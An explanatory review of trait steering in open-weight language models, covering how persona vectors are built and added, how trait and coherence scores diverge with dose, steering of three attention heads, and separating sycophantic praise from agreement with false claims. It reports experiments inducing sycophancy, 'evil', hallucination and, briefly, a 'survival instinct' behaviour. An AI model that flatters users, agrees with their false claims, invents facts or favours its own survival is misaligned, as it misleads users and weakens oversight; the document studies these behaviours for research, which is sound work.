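# Trait steering in language models: character, style, sycophancy and persona drift

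## How trait steering works and what would count as character

Trait steering changes the personality that a large language model displays, without retraining the model or giving it new instructions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text so far. Activation steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations while the model runs. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same. When the vector represents a character trait such as altruism or agreeableness, researchers usually call it a persona vector, and the steered model tends to produce text that a reader would describe as more altruistic or agreeable.

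It is less clear whether such a change affects a model's character or only its style. An altruism vector might alter how much money the model gives away in a game, how it describes itself, and how it treats a user fifty messages into a conversation. Or it might make the model use the word "kind" more often while making the same decisions. A trait counts as coherent character if it shows in style, self-description and decisions, and holds across contexts and over time. A change is stylistic if it alters wording, tone or framing but leaves decisions and judgements much as they were.

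Almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because researchers need access to a model's activations to add a vector to them. Most of these models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the findings carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The first layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, and each later layer does the same with the sum it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this path through the layers as a "residual stream". At any depth, the stream holds the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier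 layers. The model predicts the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

With h for the stream, each step has the form

h (after) = h (before) + output of the layer.

Strictly, each layer adds to the vector twice. First an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

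The additive design makes steering simple. A researcher can add a vector to the stream just as a layer does, and later layers process the sum the same way regardless of where the vector came from. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added halfway through the model can affect every layer after it. Their experiments used toy transformers with at most two layers, but large models have the same running sum because it is part of the architecture.

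### From one pair of words to persona vectors

Steering also requires choosing which vector to add. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called activation addition. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer for each, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient", which sets the strength of the steering, and added the result to the activations while the model continued another text. After the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A similar vector for weddings, added to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL at the best layer, produced wedding words in more than 90% of completions,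 compared with about 2% without it. These vectors changed sentiment and topic, which falls short of changing a trait.

A single pair of prompts also introduces incidental differences, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite, and the researchers took the difference in activations at that letter. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one example, a user proposed eating nothing but dessert. The smaller model called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, but declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat with the vector subtracted.

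In 2025 Chen and colleagues used whole responses instead of answer letters and introduced the term persona vectors. Several groups have since rebuilt their procedure, which is now standard.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reproduce it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They start with five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and 20 questions. Sycophancy, for example, means telling users what they want to hear, through praise or agreement, at the cost of accuracy. For this trait, one system prompt tells the model to agree with the user's opinions even if accuracy suffers, and its counterpart asks for honesty even if that means disagreeing. The model answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. Other groups use different numbers of prompts and questions.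 For an altruism vector, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas and ended up with 500 combinations of prompt and question. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes the contrasting prompts, the questions and the scoring rubric from a description of the trait.

Models do not always follow the system prompt, so researchers filter the responses with a judge model, a second language model that rates text. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) kept a response only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for making sense. Sun and Zhang kept a pair when the altruistic response scored 50 or more for altruism and the other scored below 50.

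The researcher then records the residual stream at a given layer for every token of every surviving response, averages over the tokens of each response, and averages again over the responses in each set. Subtraction gives the steering vector:

v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait).

This is the difference-in-means method. The two sets of responses answer the same questions in the same language, so whatever they share largely cancels, leaving everything that differs between them on average. The sycophancy prompts that Izawa and colleagues reprint include instructions to flatter the user as well as to shift opinions toward the user's, and their prompts for a "passionate" persona include a recommendation to use exclamation points. The average difference between sets of responses produced with such prompts will contain tone as well as disposition, in proportions that nobody has chosen.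 A persona vector may therefore produce a stylistic change simply because the responses used to compute it differed in style.

### The steering equation in two dimensions

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the stream h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αv,

where α is the dose. A positive α pushes toward the trait, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone.

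Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream had two entries per token instead of thousands. Three sycophantic responses have average activations of (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), and three candid ones have (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). The sycophantic mean is (4, 2) and the candid mean is (1, 1), so v = (3, 1). While the model is answering a new question, the stream at this layer is h = (1, 3). Adding αv gives (4, 4) with α = 1, (2.5, 3.5) with α = 0.5, and (−2, 2) with α = −1. The layers above use the new value as their input, and the addition happens again at the next token.

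With α = 4, the stream would be at (13, 7), far from any of the six responses used to compute the vector. This distance is one suggested reason text collapses at high values of α.

The size of α means little outside its own experiment. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) scales every steering vector to length 1, whereas Wu and Henriksson keep the length that the subtraction gives. The vector (3, 1) has a length of about 3.2, so α = 2 on the raw vector adds as much as α = 6.3 on the scaled one. Researchers also add their vectors in different places. Izawa and colleagues steer every token of the response at a single layer. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B at all layers, but only at the last token of the input, and got gibberish when α was above 0.4. Sun and Zhang could raise α to about 3 with Qwen 2.5-7B before text quality became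 a serious concern.

The same vector can also be used to measure the trait. Multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection, a number that grows as the stream points more in the direction of the trait. In the example, it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 before steering and 3 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 16 after a dose of 1. Sun and Zhang found that system prompts encouraging altruism raise the projection on their altruism vector without any steering. After steering, a higher projection at the steered layer doesn't show that steering worked, because adding the vector raises the projection by arithmetic, so the evidence has to come from what the model does next.

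### Trait scores and coherence scores

Most studies get that evidence from two ratings. For the trait score, a judge model receives the question, the response and a description of the trait, and returns a number from 0 (the trait is absent) to 100 (strongly present). For the coherence score, it rates whether the response is clear and makes sense. In the wording that Izawa and colleagues print, 0 means invalid English, 50 means rambling, and 100 means that the model plainly understood the question. A completely incorrect answer can still score 100. The coherence score doesn't measure coherence of character, so a fluent paragraph of flattery followed by an equally fluent paragraph of scorn would score very well.

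Izawa and colleagues calculate the judge's score as a weighted sum of the integers between 0 and 100 among its twenty most likely next tokens. They also compared the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with three human readers, who picked which of two responses showed more of the trait or was more coherent. The readers agreed with the judge in 92.8% of cases on traits and 91.7% on coherence. But every pair had one response that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so the comparison covers only large differences. Judge models also have other weaknesses.

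Researchers also use these scores to pick which layer to steer. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports steering at many layers, one at a time, with a dose of 2, and keeping the layer with the highest trait score among those where coherence stayed at 50 or above. This is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but it favours whatever impresses a reader of the text, which may be wording.

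A trait score needs to be compared with the unsteered model's score. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with and without steering. They call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores 70 or more and the largest steering dose adds no more than 10 points. All nine of their traits for task-performing agents, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Someone who steered either model toward resourcefulness and reported only the final score would report a high score even though steering had added little to it. Sycophancy, by contrast, started low and rose with the dose.

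### The Big Five

Researchers defined sycophancy as a fault of AI assistants. To describe personality more broadly, many of them borrow the Big Five, the standard dimensions in research on human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at these through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together across many people. Some questionnaires reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

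Frising and Balcells use a questionnaire of 50 statements from the International Personality Item Pool, ten for each dimension. The respondent rates each statement on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Agreeing with "I am the life of the party" raises the extraversion score, and agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" lowers it. Agreeing with "I feel little concern for others" lowers the agreeableness score. When a language model fills in a questionnaire like this, its answers are a self-report, meaning the model's description of itself.

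Because the questionnaire gives graded scores, a researcher can look for a direction that tracks the amount of a trait instead of its presence or absence. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer all 50 items as each of 406 fictional characters. They recorded activations while the model answered other questions in character, then fitted a linear regression to predict the trait score from the activations and used its weights as the steering vector. *Persona Non Grata* uses a method closer to the difference in means. It takes last-token activations from 200 pairs of sentences per dimension, with each pair matched for length, topic and syntax, and flips the sign of the vector to get the low end of a trait. Matching the sentences should keep some incidental differences of style out of the vector. Flipping the sign assumes that the model represents carelessness, for example, as the exact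 opposite of conscientiousness. Sun and Zhang's results cast doubt on this assumption for altruism, because subtracting their vector did not reliably make the model more selfish.

### Five tests of character

Judging only how a response reads cannot distinguish a model that is generous from one that merely sounds generous. It can help to test whether the trait also affects the model's decisions, matches its self-report, transfers to new tasks, persists under competing instructions, and lasts through a conversation.

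Neither failing nor passing one of these tests is conclusive. A model may fail because the vector is poor, the steering is too weak, the measure is too coarse to detect a real difference, or the unsteered model already had the trait in full. People with good characters would also fail some of these tests on some days. An outgoing person, for example, keeps quiet at a funeral. A model may pass even though the vector changes only one kind of choice.

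Decisions come first because they can contradict the prose around them. The test needs a choice that researchers can record without judging tone, such as a sum of money. Sun and Zhang tested Qwen 2.5-7B on six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with altruism steering at a dose of 3. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much compensation to offer for a loss it caused. Between doses of 0 and 5, the altruism ratings tripled but the offer rose by only half, so reporting the ratings alone would have considerably overstated the change in behavior.

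Testing whether a model's self-report agrees with its behavior requires measuring both under the same vector and dose. Frising and Balcells provide the self-report measurement. They gave Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As the dose rose, their most reliable vector shifted the model's choices from one set to the other. This is a clear effect on self-description, but it isn't obvious what fact about a language model would make an item like "I make friends easily" true. If the steered model behaved no more sociably with users, the questionnaire would have measured only a change in how the model answers questionnaires.

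A test of transfer should use a task unlike the questions that produced the vector, and the change should go in the direction that the trait predicts. Wu and Henriksson used steered models to grade short school answers. Across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, vectors for "evil" and "impolite" tended to make the grading harsher, and steering toward "good" or "optimistic" made it more lenient. The shifts were at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the Qwen models. For gpt-oss-20b, subtracting the "evil" vector raised the average grade by 0.233. Harsher grading under a hostile persona looks like an effect of the trait. When the same vectors steered the writing of answers, however, Qwen3-4B did worse under all seven reversed vectors, including the one meant to make it more factual. An effect like that has transferred to a new task, but it is damage and should not count as character.

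Null results on this test can be just as hard to interpret. Frising and Balcells saw little change when they gave their steered model open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a difficult decision. They caution that personality may show only subtly in such answers, that they had no good metric for it, and that the scenario may have overridden the vector's effect.

Competing instructions test that last possibility directly. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, their steering had no observable effect. The model picked the extravert's statements at every dose, including doses that had previously made it answer as an introvert. Panickssery and colleagues got a different result with Llama 2 13B Chat. When a system prompt told the model to avoid a behaviour, adding the vector still raised the average probability of the answer matching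 that behaviour from 0.47 to 0.68 for hallucination and from 0.26 to 0.54 for survival instinct, though for sycophancy it fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. The two studies used different models and traits, and they built the vectors and added them in different ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. It is also unclear whether steering should override instructions. If steering toward warmth made an assistant ignore a user's request for a blunt answer, the assistant would pass the test but be worse at its job.

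The test of duration is whether the trait is still there after many exchanges. Sun and Zhang's games can't be used to test this, because each consists of a single anonymous decision. Even unsteered models don't keep a fully stable persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of chat models, the helpful assistant, to a direction in activation space, and reports that models can move away from it in certain kinds of natural conversation as well as under deliberate prompting. Such a gradual departure from the usual or assigned persona is called persona drift. In a steered conversation, the researcher normally adds the same vector at every new token, so the push stays constant while the text grows and the model's own earlier replies become part of its input. A steered trait may therefore fade because the accumulated context outweighs the vector, or persist because of those earlier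 replies. Running the same conversation without the vector shows how far the default persona would have moved by itself.

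## How trait scores and text quality part as the dose rises

All of these tests depend on the dose. With too little steering there is no change to measure, and with too much the model can no longer answer the question. For many traits, only a narrow range of doses makes the trait strong while the text still makes sense, and the usual checks on model quality do not show where that range ends.

Izawa and colleagues measured this for six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three are relevant to safety: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts to appear knowledgeable). The other three are humorous, passionate and "loser", a persona that expects failure and discourages effort. The researchers asked each model 20 new questions under the same ten system prompts they had used to produce the vector, and averaged the scores over five runs.

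### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

Subtracting a vector made the responses more neutral, and coherence declined gradually once the dose exceeded what was needed to suppress the trait. Adding the vector made coherence fall more steeply, starting at smaller doses, for all six personas and in both models.

Izawa and colleagues print some of Qwen2.5-7B's responses with their scores. In these examples, they applied the vector in addition to a system prompt requesting the trait. The humorous persona explained how to recycle household items, and the loser persona advised someone who had missed a deadline.

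| Dose | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a dose of 0, the recycling advice compares plastic bottles to old friends from kindergarten. At a dose of 2, much of it is the word "like" repeated. The prompt had already supplied nearly all the humour, so the first unit of steering raised the trait score by 3 points, while coherence fell by 33. For the loser persona, the same dose raised the trait score by 35 points and lowered coherence by 19. These are single responses, so they illustrate what the scores mean but are weak evidence about averages.

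The humour score eventually drops as well, presumably because a judge finds few jokes in incoherent text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this rise and fall in trait scores for most personas, while coherence falls steadily. A middling trait score can therefore come from a dose that is too low or far too high, and only the coherence score can distinguish the two.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what chat models normally write. These models mostly produce neutral, helpful text, so suppressing malice moves them toward their usual output, while amplifying malice moves them toward text they rarely produce. They did not test this explanation separately, but results on writing style fit it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared many stylistic traits in a Qwen and a Llama model. Bullet points, step-by-step explanation and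 formal tone were among the ten easiest traits to steer in both models, and rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten hardest. The easy traits tended to be ones that language models often show without steering. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, whereas Llama more often left the trait unexpressed.

### What standard benchmarks miss

Researchers often check for damage with a benchmark unrelated to the trait, commonly MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at doses where the text had already broken down. Researchers who checked only MMLU scores could have reported that steering did no harm.

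The format of the test probably explains much of this. A multiple-choice question needs one correct letter, while an open-ended answer needs hundreds of tokens, each of which builds on any earlier mistakes. Some studies don't have the model write anything, so their tests can't detect rambling. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, graded MMLU using the model's internal scores for the possible answers, and found losses of at most 2.25 percentage points across 11 models within its main range of doses.

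Earlier work hinted at the same gap. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell by only a couple of points at doses of 1 and −1, and that large doses degraded open-ended text. Because those two results come from different doses, the small doses might simply have done little harm of any kind. Izawa and colleagues' result is more informative because MMLU scores held up at the same doses that ruined the text.

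They also measured perplexity by feeding each steered response back into the unsteered model and calculating how improbable the tokens were under that model. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose about as much whether they amplified or suppressed the trait, although coherence collapsed much faster under amplification. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose markedly under amplification and roughly tracked the loss of coherence.

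*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that perplexity measures how likely a text is under a particular distribution, not how good or useful it is. A response that repeats one word can therefore have lower perplexity than a good joke. But perplexity can still track quality. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion, and found that cross-entropy, from which perplexity is calculated, rose at high doses of uniform steering much as judged coherence fell. Whether perplexity detects a collapse seems to depend on the model and the vector.

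Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, declined modestly in Izawa and colleagues' experiments, but coherence had already collapsed at smaller doses. An evaluation therefore needs to include open-ended answers and have a person or a model read them.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A judge rated the fluency and relevance of open-ended answers, and other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. As the dose rose, both the intended effect and the combined side effects generally grew. The steering targets were 500 concepts from a catalogue of features inside Gemma models, so the result applies to steering in general rather than to character traits in particular.

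### Why the text breaks down

Izawa and colleagues attribute the decline in text quality to steering in the residual stream. Every earlier layer adds to the stream, so it contains information about facts, places, dates and much else alongside information about a persona. They suspect that steering there amplifies unrelated "noise" along with the trait.

Steering adds αv to h, so a larger dose scales up all of v, including any part unrelated to the trait, but does not multiply anything already in h. In the two-dimensional example, v was (3, 1). Suppose that the first number tracked sycophancy and the second tracked sentence length. A dose of 1 would add 3 units of sycophancy and 1 of length, and a dose of 4 would add 12 and 4. The ratio stays 3 to 1 at every dose, so improving it would require a cleaner vector or a better place to add it.

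*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation. A model's activations normally stay within or near a limited region, called a manifold, and later layers can reliably process only activations from that region. On this view, a large enough dose pushes activations outside the region and ruins the text, even if the vector contains only the trait.

To study this, Xu and colleagues separate a model's "preference" for a concept from its "utility", its ability to produce a valid answer at all. They take two answers to the same question, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review, and find the probability that the model gives to each, here P(+) and P(−). Then

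preference = log [P(+) / P(−)]

utility = log [(P(+) + P(−)) / (1 − P(+) − P(−))].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the glowing review has a probability of 0.03 and the damning one 0.01. Preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and utility is log (0.04 / 0.96), or about −3.2. After steering, the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.001. Preference has doubled to 2.2, because the glowing review is now nine times as likely as the damning one. Utility has dropped to −4.6, because the combined probability of the two reviews has fallen from 0.04 to 0.01. A weakness of the measure is that utility drops whether the missing probability has gone to gibberish or to good reviews in other words.

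In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose roughly in a straight line at small doses and then levelled off. Utility was highest near a dose of 0 and fell on either side. Small changes to the models' weights produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors. Izawa and colleagues' explanation could still hold, because the output of the weights Xu and colleagues changed also goes into the residual stream.

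*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be as long as the activation it modifies, or longer. It proposes leaving the vector unchanged and using a second model, trained on ordinary activations, to move each steered activation back toward the normal region with the aim of preserving its meaning. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) identifies another cause of declining text quality in methods that steer inside the attention component, where the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to. Several of these mechanisms could be at work at once, and they need different fixes.

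### From the whole stream to three heads

Izawa and colleagues' fix is to add the vector where they think the persona arises, before it mixes with everything else in the stream. An attention component adds up the outputs of several heads that work in parallel. The aim is to find the few heads that contribute most to a persona and steer only those.

To find the right layer, they first computed the trait vector at many points in the model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. In the residual stream, the trait vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention component of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed nearly constant up to the last layer.

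A sharp turn might only mark a point where the model changes how it represents all text. To check this, they repeated the comparison with activations from answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no such turn at that layer, and Qwen showed only a weak one. They also steered each component's output separately at a dose of 2.5. Trait scores rose substantially only when they steered the attention layers they had identified, and steering the multilayer perceptrons had little effect.

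The next step was to score the heads in that layer. If c is a head's contribution to the trait vector and a is the trait vector of the whole attention component, the score is

s = c · a,

where the dot stands for the same calculation as in the projection. Take three heads with contributions (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Together they give a = (3, 2), so their scores are 9, 5 and −1. The head with a score of 9 does most to produce the trait vector, and the one with −1 works slightly against it.

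Izawa and colleagues found that heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen stood out for five of the six personas. For hallucination, they used three different heads in layer 19. In Llama, they used the same three heads of layer 14 for all six personas. They call these style modulation heads and steer only them, adding to each head its own part of the persona vector. The trait grows more slowly this way, so they used doses of up to 14.

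They also tested whether a persona depends on these heads. They used a system prompt to elicit the trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero in up to three layers, starting with layer 20 in Qwen. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed the same. Removing other heads hardly affected the trait.

The drop in trait scores is good evidence that prompted personas depend on these heads. The stable MMLU scores are weaker evidence that the heads have nothing to do with factual knowledge, because removing random heads left MMLU scores just as stable. Qwen seems able to lose a few heads almost anywhere without a measurable loss of knowledge.

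### How much of a trait fits into readable text

Since each method reaches a given trait score at a different dose, a fair comparison has to hold text quality fixed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this by setting a target coherence score and searching for the dose that produces it. The search raises the dose when coherence is above the target and lowers it when coherence is below. The result is the trait score at the final dose.

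Izawa and colleagues instead average over a range of coherence scores, from 80 up to the highest level that all the methods reach. At each level, they take a method's best trait score among outputs with at least that much coherence. Suppose that four doses give trait scores of 10, 40, 75 and 95, with coherence scores of 95, 88, 82 and 60. The trait score of 95 is excluded because its coherence is below 80, and the average between 80 and 95 is about 31.

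The table shows their results when the system prompt asked for a neutral assistant and only the vector was inducing the trait. Each cell lists the figure for Qwen2.5-7B first, then the one for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Persona | Stream after the perceptron | Stream after attention | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 14.3 / 18.4 | 22.3 / 41.4 | 18.2 / 29.4 |
| Sycophancy | 22.7 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 31.5 | 49.3 / 31.4 |
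| Hallucination | 48.2 / 26.4 | 62.7 / 56.3 | 69.0 / 38.5 |
| Humorous | 17.8 / 25.9 | 29.6 / 42.4 | 60.7 / 66.5 |
| Loser | 43.1 / 40.4 | 33.7 / 45.6 | 50.7 / 53.8 |
| Passionate | 90.3 / 87.7 | 94.3 / 92.4 | 94.8 / 94.5 |

Steering three attention heads more than doubled the humour score in both models and the sycophancy score in Qwen, compared with steering at the usual place, the residual stream after the MLP. Passion scores had little room to rise. No method made Qwen very evil while keeping its text readable, and the best evil score was 25.8, from steering the whole attention output. When the researchers used the vectors to suppress a trait requested in the system prompt, steering the three heads did best or tied for best in every case.

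The size of the advantage depends on how one draws the curve between the tested doses. Izawa and colleagues also report results for a less generous curve, where humour in Qwen scores 40.8 with the three heads and 10.7 with the usual method, so an advantage remains. For the loser persona, the scores fall to 9.5 and 3.6.

Noise from the residual stream's mixed contents can't fully explain the results in the middle column of the table. Steering the stream right after attention beat steering at the usual place in 11 of 12 cases, even though the two points are only half a layer apart and the stream's contents are mixed at both. For Llama's three safety-related personas, it also beat steering the three heads, though only slightly for sycophancy.

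It is also unclear how far the method extends to other models. Izawa and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and found important heads spread over several layers in each. When they steered the attention output in the Gemma model, coherence didn't drop even at the highest trait scores, so inducing a strong trait doesn't always make the text less coherent.

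### Do these heads carry style or character?

Izawa and colleagues write that "style modulation heads" mainly affect style, with minimal impact on factual content or instruction following. In a summary for general readers, they look forward to systems that "adapt their tone without losing their fundamental reasoning capabilities." If the heads do mainly affect style, a persona vector for evil or sycophancy is largely a vector for a manner of speaking.

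Some evidence supports this. Malice, flattery, jokes and defeatism have little in common as values or goals, but all of them depart from the voice of a neutral assistant, so one set of heads could plausibly handle that departure. The exception in Qwen also fits, because hallucination is the persona most directly about content, and it was the only one that relied on other heads and changed MMLU scores. But in Llama, hallucination shares its heads with the other five personas, so this pattern appears in only one model.

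MMLU questions don't include a user's opinion for the model to adopt, so a thoroughly sycophantic model could get the same score as a candid one. The test does show that the model still has the knowledge, but the model may no longer use it when a user gets something wrong. By contrast, a high trait score for some personas means a change of style by definition, because the judge is instructed to look for vivid language and a lively tone in the passionate persona, and for jokes and wordplay in the humorous one.

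Other instructions direct the judge to the content of a response, such as discouraging action for the loser persona or fabricating facts for hallucination. The missed-deadline example contains a change of this kind. Without steering, the response suggests explaining the delay to the team and moving forward. At a dose of 1, it adds that it may be best to accept such things and not spend much energy on them. A user who followed that advice would behave differently.

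Izawa and colleagues also found that when they amplified the safety-related personas, steering the three heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. They conclude that harmful responses are more than "stylistic artifacts" and involve circuits that partly overlap with those used for factual reasoning and instruction following.

The experiments leave open whether persona vectors mostly carry style or may carry more than the evaluation could detect. A direct test would steer the three heads and the full stream to the same trait score and the same coherence, then give both steered models a task that records their choices. Izawa and colleagues did not include such a task. If only stream steering changed the choices, "style" would be an accurate name for what the heads carry, but if both changed them equally, the name would be too narrow.

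### Fluent text and consistent character

A model can score 80 or more for coherence and still contradict itself across conversations, because the judge reads one response at a time. For example, if the model praises a business plan in one conversation and ridicules the same plan in the next, neither the trait score nor the coherence score will reflect the contradiction.

The coherence score also reflects more than whether a response makes sense. The judge's instructions allow wrong answers but reserve 100 for answers without hallucinations, so some of the conflict between trait and coherence for the hallucination persona may come from the wording of the instructions. Izawa and colleagues noticed that responses with low coherence often contained whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. The judge may be penalising some of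 this exaggerated style as confusion.

A collapse doesn't prove that a trait was shallow, because both purely stylistic targets such as rhyme and traits such as malice can fail through incoherence. A trait can also persist after the prose stops being clear. At the highest dose in the examples, the loser persona's responses rambled and scored 37 for coherence, but they still scored 96 for the trait.

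High doses make decisions hard to interpret. In Sun and Zhang's economic games, the model's stated reasoning could fail to match its choice at these doses. An answer that breaks off into repeated words contains no choice, and a researcher who recorded it as a gift of $0 would make an altruism vector appear to have made the model selfish.

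## What a sycophancy vector changes

Sycophancy helps researchers distinguish a change of style from a change of judgement, because they can check part of it against facts. Opening a correct answer with "What a brilliant question!" changes a model's tone, but accepting a user's wrong answer changes what the model tells the user about the world.

The usual trait score doesn't separate flattery from agreement with false claims. The judge prompt in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as pleasing the user through "excessive agreement, praise, and validation", potentially at the expense of accuracy, so a response can score high by doing either or both. The system prompts that researchers use to extract sycophancy vectors also mix the two.

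### Steering praise and agreement separately

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Using arithmetic problems and simple facts, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response praised the user. If the model agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5, the agreement is sycophantic, and if it agrees that the answer is 6, the agreement is genuine. A remark such as "You are fantastic" counts as sycophantic praise whatever the answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer couldn't be due to ignorance.

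They then added each difference-in-means vector to the residual stream, one layer at a time. They steered toward sycophantic agreement and praise, but away from genuine agreement because it could not increase further. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points. The second is the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

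| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each vector mostly changed the behavior it targeted, but the choice of layer mattered. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Activations there distinguished agreement from disagreement, but not agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

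A single sycophancy vector can work even if agreement and flattery are separable behaviours. If the sycophantic responses used to build it both agree and flatter more than the candid ones, the vector contains both differences, and a positive dose raises both behaviours. A judge would report more sycophancy, but the score wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate, because a vector that contained only flattery might produce a similar score.

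Praise and agreement separated cleanly partly because of the experiment's design. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise themselves and varied it independently of correctness, whereas a model instructed to be sycophantic may well flatter and agree in the same response. They showed that the two can be separated, but not how much of each an ordinary sycophancy vector contains.

Their examples of praise are also about the user. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, most sycophantic praise exaggerated the quality of the user's work. Such flattery is more than a matter of style, because calling a weak essay excellent is also a false assessment, and a user who relies on it may submit the essay.

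The separation was weaker on harder tests, which Vennemeyer and colleagues ran only on Qwen3-30B. In one benchmark, users press a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither vector changed the amount of praise.

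### Kinds of agreement

Agreement with a false claim may cover more than one behaviour. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In its test conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral on the opinion, and the user pushes back. The assistant's next reply shows whether it gives in.

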